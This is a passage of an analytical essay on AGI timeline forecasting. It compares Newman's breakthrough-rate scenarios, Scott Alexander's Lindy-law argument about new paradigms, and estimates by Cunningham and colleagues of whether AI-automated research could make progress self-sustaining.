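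Around the start of 2025, the technology writer Steve Newman described what this could mean for AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, gains from simple scaling fade and reasoning models improve mainly on tasks with clear answers. Further progress requires breakthroughs on the scale of transformers and reasoning models, and these come only every few years. AI helps researchers look for them but at most doubles their speed, and AGI has not arrived by 2035.

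Newman's fast scenario also depends on new ideas. He reasoned that getting from GPT-4 to o3 had taken about two years and one major breakthrough, and that AGI needed several more. Even with faster progress, he found AGI before the end of 2028 hard to imagine. He expected that reaching it within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year as important as o1, probably including a way for models to keep learning after training.

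A reader replied that such breakthroughs had been more common than Newman assumed, and listed seven in about ten years: residual connections, the transformer, RLHF, the scaling hypothesis, chain-of-thought, very large mixture-of-experts models and reasoning training. Newman declined to defend his rough numbers and said he would welcome a more rigorous analysis.

The simplest calculation assumes that ideas arrive at random at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of at least one in the next t years is then 1 − e^(−rt).

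| What counts as a breakthrough | Number | Rate per year | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transformer, 2017–2026 | 1 | 0.11 | 28% |
| The four advances, 2017–2026 | 4 | 0.44 | 74% |
| The reader's list, about ten years | 7 | 0.70 | 88% |

Changing only the classification moves the answer from unlikely to very likely. Newman's fast scenario is much more demanding, because it requires about three breakthroughs in three years. The chance of that is 15% if breakthroughs arrive at the rate of the four advances and 35% if they arrive at the rate of the reader's list.

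The rates are uncertain because they rest on so few events. Four advances in nine years are compatible with average rates that put the chance of another within three years anywhere from 37% to 95% (a 90% interval). If only the transformer counts, the range is 2% to 79%. Starting the count in 2017 also inflates the rate, because the first advance on the list came that year. Leaving out the transformer gives three advances in nine years and a 63% chance of another within three.

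Rare ideas can look like a steady trend when averaged over a long period. Suppose each idea improves methods as much as ten times the compute would, which is Ho and Berg's central estimate for reasoning training. At 0.44 ideas a year, methods would improve about 2.8-fold a year on average, close to the threefold gain that many forecasters assume. A forecaster using that average would expect a gain of more than 20-fold over three years. In this example, there is a 26% chance that no idea arrives in those three years and methods do not improve.

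Events since 2025 count against part of Newman's slow scenario, in which models struggle with tasks that take people more than a few hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours, with a 50% success rate by METR's measure. Laboratories achieved this mainly by extending methods they already had in 2024, so he may have overestimated how many new ideas long tasks require. His scenario would hold up better for messy work that can't be scored automatically, but there is much less evidence about that kind of work.

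### Alexander's argument from the age of paradigms

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of AI 2027, addressed the rare-idea view in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He disputes that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. Sceptics often argue this, on the grounds that language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is therefore needed.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In the law's usual form, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that no successor appears within three years is 9/12, and the chance that one does is 25%. He dates modern deep learning to 2010. By the same rule, an advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving in a little over five years. He argues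 that even people who think AGI needs one of these shifts should therefore allow a substantial chance that AGI arrives by about 2030.

For the transformer, Lindy's law gives nearly the same forecast as the 28% from a constant rate. But its forecast also depends on which advances count as new paradigms. Alexander's own list of landmarks continues after the transformer with RLHF in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If reasoning counts as a paradigm, it is two years old, and Lindy's law gives a 60% chance of a successor within three years.

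The rule assumes that we are observing the paradigm at a random moment in its life, and it uses no information about what researchers are working on. It also gives the chance of an advance as important as the transformer, which may not be the advance AGI needs. If AGI needs two such advances, the chance of getting both within three years is much lower, under 5% at a rate of one every nine years.

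Alexander responds to the objection that researchers find the easiest ideas first. He argues that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that partly supports him, which found that steady progress in other industries has required an ever larger research effort. His argument therefore holds only while the effort keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, which cannot continue for long unless AI systems do the work.

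He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. He says scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and laboratories now have the compute. His argument is persuasive for an idea whose value shows in a small test. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea whose benefit grows with scale may look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments, so a laboratory has to commit a lot of compute before it knows how useful the idea is. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and they might have to repeat some of that work for a successor.

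Alexander's last claim is that new paradigms mostly let scaling continue once an old one stops turning compute into results. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try ideas they already have, and then progress to resume from where it stopped. Reasoning training is the best precedent, since its main ingredients were public and developers scaled it as soon as it worked. But base models strong enough for it existed at least a year before o1, so his estimate of a few months looks optimistic, and laboratories may not already have the next idea they need. Epoch AI's index rose about twice as fast after reasoning training arrived, which suggests that a new method can also speed up progress.

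### Automating the research

The classification matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Incremental engineering is easier to automate than the search for rare ideas because its results take less time and compute to check. A program can test within minutes whether rewritten code runs faster and gives the same output, whereas testing whether a new architecture is better may require a large training run.

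Anthropic reports that when given code that trains a small model and told to make it faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

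Evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

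In the Anthropic article, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that this gap may matter little because "eureka" moments are years apart and most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They name the transformer and mixture-of-experts as the rare exceptions, though mixture-of-experts is a generous choice, given its estimated gain of about twofold. Their point fits the history of large training runs well. It fits reasoning training less well, because long runs with a simple reward produced what years of incremental work on judging single steps had not.

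Cunningham and colleagues show how a mixture of easy and hard research could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose half the cost of reaching some capability comes from parts of the system that AI can improve and half from parts that need new ideas. If AI makes its half 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls to 50.5% of the original. Even if AI cut its half to zero, the total would fall only by half until a person or an AI system improved the other half.

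They also estimate whether AI's contribution is already large enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. The test is whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research effort;
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained for each proportional rise in the efficiency of methods, which they put at 6.5.

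Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold a year and that research effort also triples, so the return to research is 1. For progress to be self-sustaining, one index point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though AI's contribution seems to be rising.

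This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed yearly gain. Using Ho's best guess of tenfold (80% range 2- to 50-fold) in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Other corrections raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. If better methods pay off only with more training compute, the 6.5 is also too high. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

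Compute limits even incremental work, because that work requires experiments. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. They found the evidence inconclusive on how far extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of compute. In a demonstration by Anthropic, Claude agents designed and ran experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, compared with 23% for two people working for a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-size models, where testing takes the most compute.

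After weighing these arguments, Ho considered a rapid feedback loop in software less likely than he had before, though still possible. He gave about a 15% chance that methods would improve 100,000-fold in a year after AI research is automated. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying feedback loop, and such a loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

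### The treatment forecasters use

Current quantitative forecasts mostly treat better methods as a smooth multiplier on compute, and many add feedback from AI research. GATE does so directly. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about AI 2027, Eli Lifland discusses forecasts of effective compute and of the length of tasks models can complete. Cunningham and colleagues also use a smooth gain in their calibration, and they note that dependence on scale could make the result wrong. In a 2025 METR study they cite, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%.

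Forecasts that treat breakthroughs as rare ideas appear mainly in essays and interviews, including Newman's scenario and Sutskever's description of a return to an age of research. Favaro and Clark include a scenario in which progress stalls until something replaces the transformer, but they think it unlikely because progress has not yet slowed on any capability they measure.

Alexander recommends extrapolating the present trend, whichever view of paradigms is right. Forecasters who do this don't have to decide how much of past progress came from ideas, but they do assume that the conditions behind the trend will last. From 2024 to 2026, those conditions included fast-growing compute and a new training method that was still cheap to scale.
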